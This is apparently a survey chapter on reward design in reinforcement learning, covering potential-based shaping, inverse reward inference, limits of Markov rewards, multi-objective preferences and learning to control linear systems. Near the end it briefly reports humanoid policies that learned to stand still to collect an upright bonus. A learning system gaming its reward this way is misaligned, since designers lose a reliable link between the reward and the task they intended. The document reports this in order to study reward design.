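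$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\big] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The total depends only on the starting state, so it is the same for every policy and cannot change how they rank. If the bicycle's potential is minus its distance from the goal, and there is no discounting, each lap earns 40 as the bicycle approaches the goal and loses 40 as it moves away.

Suppose a good machine has a potential of 4 and a worn one 0. A run that leaves the machine good adds $0.5 \times 4 - 4 = -2$, and a run that wears it out adds −4. The average is −3, so the expected reward for running falls from 10 to 7.

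| State | Action | Reward | Shaped reward | Best Q-value | Best Q-value after shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | run | 10 | 7 | 14 | 10 |
| good | repair | −5 | −7 | 2 | −2 |
| worn | run | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| worn | repair | −5 | −3 | 2 | 2 |

The values of the two states are now 10 and 2 instead of 14 and 2. Both Q-values for a good machine have fallen by 4, so running is still the better choice.

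The ideal potential is the best value function. With potentials of 14 and 2, the shaped rewards in the order of the table would be 0, −12, −1 and 0, and an agent that counted only the next reward would choose correctly. A designer who knew these values would not need to train an agent, but a rough guess at them can still give the agent useful feedback sooner. Ng and colleagues show how to build potentials from the distance to a goal or from a list of subgoals.

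*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse. Any other change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by a positive number, may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. For example, the bonus for repairing only worn machines was harmless until the owner gained a new option.

If attempts end and there is no discounting, the potential must be the same at every ending. The bonuses add up to the final potential minus the initial one, so the agent may otherwise gain by falling off the bicycle close to the goal. The theorem also covers only the best policy, so a misleading potential can still slow learning, and an agent that never finds the best policy may end up with a worse one than it would have learned without shaping.

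### Inferring a reward from behaviour

A skilled driver may find it easier to drive well than to write down a reward for driving well. The inverse problem is to find a reward that explains a given behaviour.

Rudolf Kalman posed this problem for linear control in 1964. Given a stable linear control law, he asked whether it minimises any quadratic cost. Suppose the next state is $x+u$, the cost is $qx^2+ru^2$ and an observer sees the control $u=-Lx$. Solving the Riccati equation backwards gives

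$$\frac{q}{r} = \frac{L^2}{1-L}.$$

A gain of 0.618 gives a ratio of 1, as in the original example. A gain of 1.2 is also stable, since it multiplies the state by −0.2 at each step, but the formula gives a ratio of −7.2. Overshooting the target every time is therefore not optimal under any sensible cost of this form. For continuous-time systems with one input, Kalman showed that an optimal law never amplifies a disturbance at any frequency. This condition explains the wide stability margins of the linear quadratic regulator.

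Even when a cost exists, the observer learns only the ratio of $q$ to $r$. With two state variables and one control, the gain has two numbers but the state cost has three coefficients, so many costs fit the same gain even when $r$ is known.

Stuart Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, and Andrew Ng and Russell published algorithms for it in 2000. Inferring a reward from behaviour is even more ambiguous, because a reward of zero everywhere makes all policies equally good and therefore fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell looked for a reward that made the observed policy better than the alternatives by the widest possible margin, while keeping the rewards small. This gives a usable reward, but there is no way to confirm from the behaviour that it is the right one.

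Suppose an observer knows that running a good machine earns 10 and running a worn one earns nothing. The observer sees the owner run good machines and repair worn ones. Let $c$ be the unknown cost of a repair. Repairing a worn machine is worthwhile if $c$ is at most 6.67. Running a good machine is better than repairing it unless $c$ is less than −10, meaning that a repair earns more than 10. So the observer can conclude only that $c$ is between −10 and 6.67.

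Watching the same owner with another machine narrows the range. If that machine earns only 6 per run and the owner leaves it worn, a repair must cost at least 4. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives a general theory of how combining data from several tasks reduces ambiguity. It also points out that whether the ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. Repair costs of 3 and 6 lead to the same policy for the machine that earns 10, but for the machine that earns 6, repairs are worthwhile only at the lower cost.

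People's mistakes can also reveal their rewards. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues assumed that people choose each path with probability proportional to $e^{\text{return}}$, so better paths are more likely but not certain. If repairing a worn machine is worth 2 and running it is worth 1, an owner who chooses this way would repair it 73% of the time. An observer who saw that frequency, and assumed the owner followed the best policy afterwards, could calculate a cost of exactly 5. This precision comes from the assumption about how people err, under which an owner who never errs would appear to have enormous rewards at stake.

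### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Inferring a reward assumes that some reward fits the task. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal has such a reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues tested this by separating the task from the reward. A designer, Alice, has a task in mind and must write a reward that makes a learner, Bob, carry it out. Alice's task might be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. Her reward must be Markov, meaning that it depends only on the latest step.

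They proved that some tasks of each kind have no such reward. In one of their examples, which has two states and two actions, Alice accepts only the policies that choose a different action in each state. If both of these policies are optimal, both actions are optimal in each state, so the other two policies are optimal as well.

A delivery robot that passes through two corridors shows the same difficulty. It should keep left in both or right in both, so that people know what to expect. Let $f$ be the reward for its choice in the first corridor and $g$ the reward in the second, with any discount included. The values of the two acceptable policies add up to

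$$[f(L)+g(L)]+[f(R)+g(R)] = [f(L)+g(R)]+[f(R)+g(L)],$$

which is also the sum for the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both be better than the others. If the robot's state recorded which side it had used in the first corridor, the reward could simply pay for using the same side again.

In their other example, Alice cares what Bob would do in a state he never reaches, but no reward can express this because his choice there never affects the return. Similar preferences can matter in practice, since a safety engineer may well care how a controller would respond to a fire that never breaks out. A designer can sometimes avoid this problem by starting some training runs in that state.

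Where a suitable reward exists, Abel and colleagues can find it efficiently with a linear program. The requirements are linear because the discounted counts of each action, which the dual program for an MDP also uses, don't depend on the rewards. Suppose the only acceptable policy for the factory machine is to run it when good and repair it when worn. It is enough to compare this with the policies that differ from it in one action, which are always running and always repairing. Starting from a good machine, the rewards must satisfy

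$$1.6\,r_{\text{good,run}}+0.4\,r_{\text{worn,repair}} > 1.33\,r_{\text{good,run}}+0.67\,r_{\text{worn,run}}$$

and the left side must also exceed $2\,r_{\text{good,repair}}$. The original rewards do satisfy both conditions, with 14 on the left against 13.33 and −10.

Abel and colleagues then drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every case, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are not a sample of what people want, so we can't infer from these shares how often real designers will have the problem. Designers have more reason to care about a further theorem, which shows that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but none that works in both. Alice may therefore need to know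 where Bob will act before she can write a reward.

### The axioms behind a reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked what must be true of a goal for a Markov reward to express it. They describe a goal as preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles over histories. One policy is better than another if, from some time onwards, it always produces the preferable gamble.

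Their starting point is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It has four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: a person who prefers A to B still does so when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third gamble C.
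- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a utility $u$ such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. If a reward may depend on the whole history, it can express any such preferences, since each step's reward can be the change in $u$. But such a reward requires remembering the whole history.

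A fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, removes this need. Write $t\cdot A$ for an event $t$ followed by $A$. The axiom requires

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A,$$

where $\sim$ means indifference and $\gamma(t)$ is a number between 0 and 1 for each event. If $\gamma(t)=1$, for example, and a fair coin decides between a good day and a bad one, the person doesn't care which of the two a dull hour would precede. In terms of utility, the axiom says that

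$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A)-u(B)].$$

An event may therefore weaken a preference about the future but can never reverse it. Now let $B$ be the empty history, with utility 0, and call the utility of the event alone $r(t)$. The equation becomes

$$u(t\cdot A) = r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(A),$$

which is an immediate reward plus a discounted future. Bowling and colleagues also proved the converse, so a Markov reward with a discount factor for each event exists exactly when the five axioms hold. The preferences determine the discounting as well as the reward. A constant $\gamma$ below 1 gives the usual discounted return, a $\gamma$ of 1 gives total or average reward, and a $\gamma$ of 0 ends an episode.

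Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had reached a similar formula from a simpler condition, that a shared first event never changes which of two futures the agent prefers. Their formula allows the factor multiplying future utility to be greater than 1. They also showed that, under a stricter condition, a goal-seeking agent's utility is a difference of potentials, the form that lets shaping leave the optimal policy unchanged.

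The theorem explains both of the 2021 counterexamples. The robot should prefer left in the second corridor if it kept left in the first, and right if it kept right, so what it does in the first corridor reverses its preference in the second, which breaks the fifth axiom. The unreachable state conflicts with the assumption that policies matter only through the histories they produce, but it breaks no axiom.

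The reward hypothesis therefore holds for some goals but not others, and the dispute is now about whether the axioms are reasonable. The theorem also allows the designer to observe more than the agent does, so many goals that fail the fifth axiom can satisfy it once the designer's description of events includes the right memory. Extra memory doesn't help with goals that break the other four axioms.

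### Constraints, risk and several objectives

In a constrained problem, the agent maximises reward subject to a limit on something else. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives an example with two rewards, $r_1$ and $r_2$, in which the agent chooses left (L) or right (R) twice in a row. It should maximise the expected total of $r_1$ while keeping the expected total of $r_2$ at zero or above. One could think of $r_1$ as profit and $r_2$ as a pollution allowance.

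| History | Total $r_1$ | Total $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

Let A be an even chance of RL or RR, and let B be LL for certain. A has expected totals of 0.5 and 0, so it meets the constraint. B has totals of 1 and −1 and breaks it, so A is better. If each is mixed evenly with RR, A's mixture has totals of 0.25 and 0.5, and B's has 0.5 and 0. Both mixtures meet the constraint and B's earns more, so the preference reverses, which violates independence. This happens because the constraint applies to an average, so an outcome that more than meets it can offset one that breaks it.

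Continuity fails too. A is better than RR, which is better than LR because LR breaks the constraint. But mixing even a tiny chance of LR into A pushes the average of $r_2$ below zero, so no mixture of A and LR is exactly as good as RR.

The usual remedy is to maximise $r_1+\lambda r_2$ and adjust the weight $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is below 0.5, the agent always chooses LL or RL and breaks the constraint. If it is above 0.5, the agent always chooses RR and earns nothing. At 0.5, all three have the same value, so the agent has no reason to mix them in the right proportions. The best policy chooses RR half the time, so it needs randomness, which is never necessary in an ordinary MDP. The dual linear program can still find this policy, but a single reward doesn't express the goal.

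Risk causes a related difficulty. Suppose an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Its objective is the average total reward minus a penalty times the variance of the total. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward gives a total of exactly 1 every time, which is better if the penalty exceeds 2. The agent must remember the first reward to follow this policy, so Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to the fifth axiom and repair it by adding the first reward to the state.

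Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, instead say that independence rules out risk-sensitive goals. They are right about this objective. With a variance penalty of 3, a certain total of 1 scores 1, while an even chance of 1 or 2 scores $1.5-0.75=0.75$. If each is mixed evenly with a certain total of 2, the scores become 0.75 and 1.19, so the ranking reverses, which violates independence. With memory, some reward can still make the cautious choice the best one in this environment, but no reward can reproduce the whole ranking.

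A single reward can sometimes combine several objectives. A taxi company that knows how much delay it would accept for a given gain in safety can use a weighted sum of the two. A company that would accept no delay, whatever the chance of harm it prevented, also has clear preferences, but they violate the continuity axiom. Melvin Hausner worked out a theory without that axiom at RAND in 1953, in which utilities have several components and the less important ones only break ties.

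There may also be no exchange rate. The 2024 paper by Abel and colleagues draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who asks whether values such as justice and happiness can always be compared. Being unable to compare two outcomes is different from being indifferent between them. Someone indifferent between two jobs should take whichever one pays a pound more, but someone who can't compare them may still be undecided after a pound is added to one. Completeness rules out the second person's preferences.

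### Is reward enough?

In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Unlike the reward hypothesis, which is about the goals a reward can express, this larger claim is about the abilities an agent will develop in pursuing reward.

Silver and colleagues argued that maximising a simple reward in a rich environment requires many abilities. A squirrel that maximises its food must recognise nuts, climb, remember where it buried them and deal with other squirrels. Nobody has to specify a separate goal for each ability, and the common reward explains why the abilities work together. AlphaZero is good evidence, because it learned openings, tactics and endgames from a reward for the result alone. But AlphaZero could play millions of games under exact rules. Silver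 and colleagues offered no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need elsewhere, so their claim could be true in principle but of little use for building a particular system.

Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022). They argued that an intelligent agent has to balance several objectives whose importance changes, and that keeping the objectives separate makes this easier. For example, if the factory machine starts in good condition, repairing it whenever it is worn gives a discounted total of 1.6 runs and 0.4 repairs, while never repairing it gives 1.33 runs and no repairs. If the price of a repair rises from 5 to 8, an owner who has learned these totals can calculate that repairing is now worth $16-3.2=12.8$ and never repairing is worth 13.33, and stop repairing, whereas one who has learned only that the first policy was worth 14 must learn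 again.

They also argued that a single-number reward poses a safety risk, because a large enough gain in one respect can offset almost any harm in another, and an observer who sees only the total may not notice. A designer can increase the penalty for harm, but has to guess how large a gain the agent might find.

The two sides don't conflict when the weighting is fixed, because a designer can then add the objectives together in advance without changing the best policy, and Silver's argument still allows an agent to keep separate records internally. Vamplew's case is strongest where people change their priorities after training or where the trade-off isn't a weighted sum. *Three Dogmas* is milder than its title suggests. It credits the reward hypothesis with much of the field's success and recommends only that designers know which axioms they accept when they write a reward, and that they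 consider other ways of describing goals.

### Other ways to write a goal

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways to specify an objective by which rankings of policies each can produce. Linear temporal logic, for example, combines statements with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until", so a designer can require a robot to eventually reach its dock and never enter a ward. A reward machine has a small internal memory and switches between reward functions as events occur. With one memory state for each side, it solves the two-corridor problem.

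No method is best overall. Reward machines, temporal logic and long-run average reward can each express something that the other two can't. A few very general methods can express everything on the list, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that no algorithm can optimise them efficiently in general. A designer who replaces Markov rewards with something more expressive may therefore lose the algorithms and guarantees based on the Bellman equation.

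In 2025 Bernardo Ávila Pires and colleagues extended dynamic programming to goals such as keeping the total return within a given range. They added a running total to the state, another case where memory makes a goal expressible. In the same year Guy Davidson and colleagues represented goals as short programs that produce rewards, which makes it possible to build complicated goals from simple parts.

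Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare these notations to languages. On their account, a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, and a reward function gets its meaning from the preferences between policies that it produces. Two reward functions can therefore have the same meaning, just as two sentences can describe the same event. In these terms, potential-based shaping changes how a goal is written but keeps its meaning.

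They also explain why designers should combine goals rather than behaviours. Suppose one rat has learned to collect a large piece of cheese and a blue one on the left, and another has learned to collect the large piece and a pink one on the right. Averaging their paths might produce a rat that walks straight to the large piece and misses the blue and pink ones. Combining the two goals before planning produces a route to all three. Their paper provides a framework for comparing notations and proves no new limits, but it separates two questions that arguments about reward often mix together: whether a notation can express a goal, and whether an agent can compute with it.

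Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) encountered both questions when they dropped the completeness axiom, which assumes that a person can always rank two options or call them equally good. Many systems now learn a reward from people's comparisons of two attempts at a task. Someone comparing a faster car journey with a safer one may be unable to choose, and standard methods discard that answer. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* keeps it by letting people label two attempts as incomparable and learning a separate utility for each objective.

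In their model, the probability of each answer is proportional to $e$ raised to a score. Let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the first attempt's advantages over the second on two objectives.

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| first is better | $(\delta_1+\delta_2)/2$ |
| second is better | $-(\delta_1+\delta_2)/2$ |
| equally good | $\alpha$ |
| incomparable | $\kappa\,\lvert\delta_1-\delta_2\rvert/\sqrt2+\beta$ |

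The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\kappa$ describe how readily a person gives the last two answers. With $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0$ and $\kappa = 1$, the model gives a 73% chance that the person prefers the first attempt if it is ahead by 2 on both objectives. With the same constants, if the first attempt is ahead by 2 on one objective and behind by 2 on the other, the model gives an 82% chance that the person calls the two attempts incomparable.

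The extra answer makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues proved that no model with the behaviour they require can have a convex loss once there are two or more objectives. A learning algorithm may therefore settle on utilities that fit the answers poorly. The designer must also state in advance how many objectives there are. Because the result is a list of utilities, not a single reward, there is usually no single best policy. The agent can rule out policies that are worse in every respect, but someone has to choose among the rest.

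## Learning to control linear systems with and without a model, 2017 to 2026

From 2017, control theorists used the linear quadratic regulator (LQR) to compare learning with a model and learning without one. They hid the dynamics from a learning method and measured how much data it needed to get close to the best policy. For LQR that policy is known to be a linear function of the state, and it can be found by solving the Riccati equation. The comparison is harder on Atari games, because nobody knows how far an agent is from the best possible policy.

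### Recht's counting argument

Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, argued that if a complicated method fails on a simple problem, the method probably has a flaw. He thought LQR a fair test because many systems are nearly linear over the range in which they operate, and engineers work hard to make them so. He compared three ways to learn a controller:

- Nominal control is certainty equivalence with a linear model, which the designer fits by least squares to the results of random actions.
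- Least-squares policy iteration (LSPI) fits a Q-function to the observed steps, improves the policy, and repeats.
- Direct policy search changes the policy according to the total cost of whole episodes, using either REINFORCE or random search.

In a linear system with $d$ state variables, each observed step gives $d$ equations for the model, one for each variable of the next state. The same step gives only one equation for the Q-function, because the Bellman equation reduces the next state to a single value. With 10 state variables and 2 controls, the model has 120 unknown coefficients and the Q-function, which is quadratic in all 12 variables, has 78. Without noise, 12 steps can determine the model, but the Q-function needs at least 78 steps even though it has fewer unknowns.

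Direct policy search uses even less of the data. Recht considers the trivial problem of choosing $d$ numbers to minimise the sum of their squares, with random exploration of standard deviation $\sigma$. The true gradient is zero at the best choice, but REINFORCE's estimate of it has a typical size of $\sigma d^{1.5}$. With 100 numbers and $\sigma=1$, that is about 1,000, so the learner must average a great many samples to get an estimate close to zero.

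### Two experiments

Recht's easier test was a double integrator, an object of unit mass that a force $u$ pushes along a line:

$$\text{position}_{t+1} = \text{position}_t + \text{velocity}_t, \qquad \text{velocity}_{t+1} = \text{velocity}_t + u_t.$$

The object started at −1, and the controller was meant to bring it to 0 without using much force. Each episode lasted ten steps and included a little noise. After one episode, nominal control had estimated the coefficients correctly to three digits, and its controller was nearly optimal. LSPI also did well with ten observations. Policy gradient needed thousands of times as many samples as nominal control, although its policy had only two numbers to learn. Recht couldn't get it to converge without a baseline and an adaptive step size.

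The harder test was an idealised data centre with three heat sources, each with its own cooling device. Without cooling, each source's temperature grows by 1% at every step, and adjacent sources exchange a little heat. The cost function weights squared cooling effort 1,000 times as heavily as squared temperature, so a controller designed as if a source were stable will hardly cool it.

For a single source without neighbours and with a multiplier of 1.01, the best gain is 0.042, which reduces the temperature by about 3% a step. If noisy data lead the designer to estimate the multiplier as 0.95, the Riccati equation gives a gain of only 0.009. The real source needs a gain above 0.01, so its temperature grows without limit.

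Nominal control often failed in this way in Recht's experiment. A robust design he had developed with Sarah Dean and others did much better. It repeatedly simulates new data and refits the model to estimate how wrong the fitted model might be, then applies robust control to all the systems within that error. The design performed only slightly worse with this estimate than with the exact error.

Model-free methods did worst. Even with up to ten times as much data, LSPI did not find a decent controller, and it now did worse than random search. Recht suspected that this was because LSPI needs a stabilising controller at every iteration and careful tuning of the discount factor. Buşoniu, de Bruin and colleagues (2018) write in *Reinforcement learning for control* that artificial intelligence researchers look almost exclusively at performance under a chosen reward, whereas control engineers put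 stability first. The difference matters here because an average reward over short episodes can hide a slow instability like that of the heat sources.

### A proved gap

Recht's counting argument was only suggestive, because it compared upper bounds on the data each method needs, and an upper bound may be high only because nobody has found a better proof. Tu and Recht (2019) proved the missing lower bounds for model-free methods in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*.

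They proved that, for evaluating a fixed policy, a fitted model eventually gives a smaller error than least-squares temporal-difference learning. In one family of systems, the squared error after $n$ steps is proportional to $d^2/n$ with a model and at least $d^3/n$ without one. The model-free method therefore needs about $d$ times as much data, which matches the counting argument.

They studied the problem of finding a policy in systems where control inputs are not penalised and can cancel the predictable part of the next state. Each episode has $H$ steps, and the amount of extra data REINFORCE needs depends on its baseline. The last column uses $d=10$, $p=2$ and $H=10$ and ignores constant factors.

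| Method | Episodes needed, relative to a fitted model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| fitted model | 1 | 1 |
| REINFORCE, effectively no baseline | at least $H^2d^2$ | 10,000 |
| REINFORCE, true value function | at least $Hd$ | 100 |
| REINFORCE, true advantage | at least $p$ | 2 |

With the true advantage, the gap is small, and with one control it disappears from these rates. But computing the true advantage requires the dynamics, which the agent is not supposed to know. Tu and Recht gave the agent the true advantage, so the comparison favours REINFORCE. They also proved that, in this family, no method restricted to noisy linear policies could improve on the fitted model's dependence on $d$ and $p$. The results hold in the limit of large amounts of data, and the second covers only this family, which they chose because policy gradient is sure to converge there.

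### Why policy gradient converges at all

A policy gradient method could also get stuck at a poor policy, because the LQR cost is not a convex function of the gain. Suppose two controls can move two state variables freely. One linear controller sets the next state to $(4x_2, 0)$, and another sets it to $(0, 4x_1)$. Both bring any state to zero in two steps, so both have finite cost. Averaging their gains gives a controller that sets the next state to $(2x_2, 2x_1)$. This doubles the size of the state at every step, so the cost is infinite.

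Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proved that gradient descent still reaches the best policy. If $C(L)$ is the cost of a gain $L$, and $L^*$ is the best gain, then

$$C(L) - C(L^*) \le \lambda\,\|\nabla C(L)\|^2$$

for some constant $\lambda$. A policy with a zero gradient must therefore be optimal, so there are no false minima to stop at. In the simple problem where the next state is $x+u$ and the cost is $x^2+u^2$, the cost from $x=1$ and its slope are

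$$C(L) = \frac{1+L^2}{2L-L^2}, \qquad C'(L) = \frac{2(L^2+L-1)}{(2L-L^2)^2}.$$

The system is stable for gains between 0 and 2, and in that range the slope is zero only at the best gain, 0.618. Gradient descent from a gain of 1, with a step size of 0.1, moves to 0.8 and then 0.70. Fazel and colleagues showed that policy iteration is a special case of a more refined gradient method. From the same starting gain, it moves to 0.667 and then 0.619.

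The theorem also covers gradients that the agent estimates from simulated episodes, and the number of episodes grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The starting states must vary in every direction, or the agent may never see the effect of part of its policy. The first policy must also be stable already, since otherwise the cost is infinite. Doing nothing is unstable for the three heat sources, so the theorem assumes that someone has already found a stable policy, which nominal control failed to do.

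Later bounds were much tighter. Mohammadi, Zare and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and sample complexity of gradient methods*, showed that for random search in continuous time, the number of evaluations needs to grow only as $\ln(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted excess cost. Reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 then doubles the number of evaluations, whereas under the best earlier bound, $1/\epsilon$, it multiplies the number by 100. Their method compares two policies from the same starting state, with no later disturbances, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible with a real plant. Jin, Schmitt and Wen (2020), in *On the Analysis of Model-Free Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, found that adding a critic also reduces the data that policy gradient needs. None of these results closes the gap that Tu and Recht had proved, because convergence guarantees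 only that a method eventually reaches the solution.

### When to trust the fitted model

Recht noted that nominal control seems to work well in industry despite its failures on the heat sources, and called explaining when it is stable a great open problem. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) gave an answer. If the model's error $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the nominal controller is stable and its excess cost is at most proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. The bound for the earlier robust design was proportional to $\varepsilon$.

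The square appears because the cost is flat near its minimum. Suppose the next state is $x+u$ but the designer believes it is $x+bu$.

| Believed $b$ | Error | Resulting gain | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.618 | 0% |
| 1.1 | 10% | 0.591 | 0.14% |
| 1.2 | 20% | 0.566 | 0.54% |

Doubling the error $\varepsilon$ roughly quadruples the excess cost of nominal control. The error usually shrinks as one over the square root of the amount of data, so a hundred times more data reduces the bound on excess cost by a factor of 100 for nominal control but only 10 for the robust design.

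However, the guarantee for nominal control holds only when the error is much smaller. A designer with little data should therefore prefer the robust controller and accept a somewhat higher cost, but the robust controller offers little benefit when data is plentiful. This fits the experiments, in which nominal control was excellent on the double integrator and dangerous on the heat sources.

### Learning without a practice run

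In the settings described so far, the agent could experiment first and perform later. An adaptive controller has to do both at once in a single run. Its regret after $n$ steps is its total cost minus $n$ times the lowest possible average cost per step. In 2011 Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and Csaba Szepesvári achieved regret proportional to $\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, by acting as if the most favourable plausible model were true. Finding that model required solving a hard optimisation problem, and Recht wrote in 2018 that no known method was both efficient to compute and optimal in cost.

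The $\varepsilon^2$ bound led to one in which the controller follows the best policy for its latest model and adds random noise of variance $s^2$ to its actions. The noise adds about $ns^2$ to the total cost and reduces the model's error to about $1/(s\sqrt n)$. The total cost of acting on a wrong model is $n$ times the excess cost per step. The controller picks the $s^2$ that balances these two costs. The last column again ignores constants and logarithms.

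| Controller | Cost of model errors | Best $s^2$ | Regret | Regret at $n = 10^6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robust | $\sqrt n/s$ | $n^{-1/3}$ | $n^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
| nominal | $1/s^2$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{1/2}$ | 1,000 |

Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, proved that for any algorithm and almost any system, there is a similar system on which the regret grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{p^2 d\,n}$, up to logarithmic factors. Some researchers had hoped that cleverer exploration could reduce the regret to a power of $\ln n$, as it can in many simpler problems with a bowl-shaped cost, but this bound rules that out.

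The reason is that data collected under good control lacks the information needed to improve it. Let the next state be $ax+bu$, apart from noise. With the gain fixed at 0.618, it is $(a-0.618b)x$. The system with $a=b=1$ then produces the same data as one with $a=1.062$ and $b=1.1$, whose best gain is 0.639. To distinguish the two systems, the controller must deviate from its best guess, which reduces its reward.

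Simchowitz and Foster also proved that added noise attains the bound if the controller keeps updating its model. With 100 state variables and 2 controls, the dimension-dependent factor in their guarantee is about 50 times smaller than in the earlier one by Mania and colleagues. Feldbaum's exact dual control would use far more sophisticated probes, but by this worst-case measure it could improve on noise only by constant and logarithmic factors. Constant factors can still matter a great deal for a plant that will run for a few thousand steps.

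### Random search learns to walk

Critics could object that a linear test is weak evidence about the hard problems that researchers had built deep reinforcement learning to solve. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) therefore tried a very simple method on the field's own benchmark, in which simulated bodies must learn to move forward in the physics simulator MuJoCo.

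They used linear policies, as in LQR, instead of neural networks. The method makes two copies of the policy, adds a random change to the coefficients of one and subtracts it from those of the other, runs both, and moves the original coefficients towards the better copy. It averages these moves over many random changes. The team also rescaled the states and the step size, and in some versions dropped the least promising changes. The table compares the method's best average reward with that of soft actor-critic, a leading deep method, after equal numbers of simulated steps.

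| Task | Steps (millions) | Random search | Soft actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 | 3,306 | about 3,000 |
| Walker | 5 | 4,205 | about 3,500 |
| Half-cheetah | 10 | 5,024 | about 11,500 |
| Ant | 10 | 2,072 | about 2,500 |

Random search did better in two of these four comparisons and much worse on the half-cheetah. On the humanoid, the hardest body, it reached a reward of 11,600, the highest reported at the time. It typically took 21 minutes to pass 6,000 on a machine with 48 processors.

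The comparison is imperfect because Mania and colleagues averaged over three random seeds, chose the settings that worked best on those seeds, and took rival methods' scores from published graphs. They criticised this practice and ran their method again with 100 new seeds. It succeeded about 70% of the time on most tasks but only 20% of the time on the walker. Some humanoids learned to hop on one leg, walk backwards or move in a swirl.

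The team also had to change the reward used in training. The humanoid earns a bonus of 5 for each step it stays upright, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns nearly 5,000. Earlier studies had set the threshold for successful learning as low as 2,500. Random search kept finding policies that stood still, so the team removed the bonus during training and restored it for the final scores.

These results show that the benchmark was easier than researchers had believed and that a deep network was often unnecessary, but they do not show that models are unnecessary. On the three heat sources, the same random search needed orders of magnitude more data than fitting a model did.

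### Does LQR favour models?

The main reply to Recht's case is that LQR is unusually well suited to model-based methods. The designer knows that the dynamics are linear, least squares fits them easily, and solving the Riccati equation then gives the best policy. A walking robot's dynamics change whenever a foot touches the ground, but a linear policy can be enough to control it. The policy is then much simpler than the model, so it may be easier to learn directly.

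Qu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Model-Based and Model-Free Methods for Nonlinear Control*, point out that model-free methods have had most of their success on nonlinear systems, where a model of the wrong form can mislead the designer. They also show that the reassuring theory for policy gradient is fragile. In one example the next state is

$$0.5x + u + \frac{0.01x}{1+0.9\sin x}.$$

The last term is never more than a tenth of $x$, but it gives the cost many false minima, and a search from an arbitrary gain may stop at one. The best gain for the linear part alone lies close to the true optimum, so Qu and colleagues start there and use model-free search to correct for the nonlinear part. They prove that this works if the nonlinear part is small and smooth enough.

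For walking, Recht pointed to model predictive control instead. The MuJoCo tasks were originally tests for a form of this method, which kept the simulated robots upright even with a poor model because it replanned at every step. He thought the resulting gaits looked considerably better than those that reinforcement learning usually produced.

More recent theory also supports using models for strongly nonlinear systems. *The Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Muehlebach, He and Jordan, 2025) considers an agent with a set of candidate models and a single run without resets. The agent scores each model by the sum $S$ of its squared prediction errors, with less weight on errors at very large states and actions. Every few steps it picks a model with probability proportional to $e^{-\eta S}$, where $\eta$ is a constant, and follows a policy designed for that model, with some noise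 added. If two models score 10 and 13 and $\eta=1$, it picks the one that scored 10 95% of the time. The rule resembles Thompson sampling with extra exploration.

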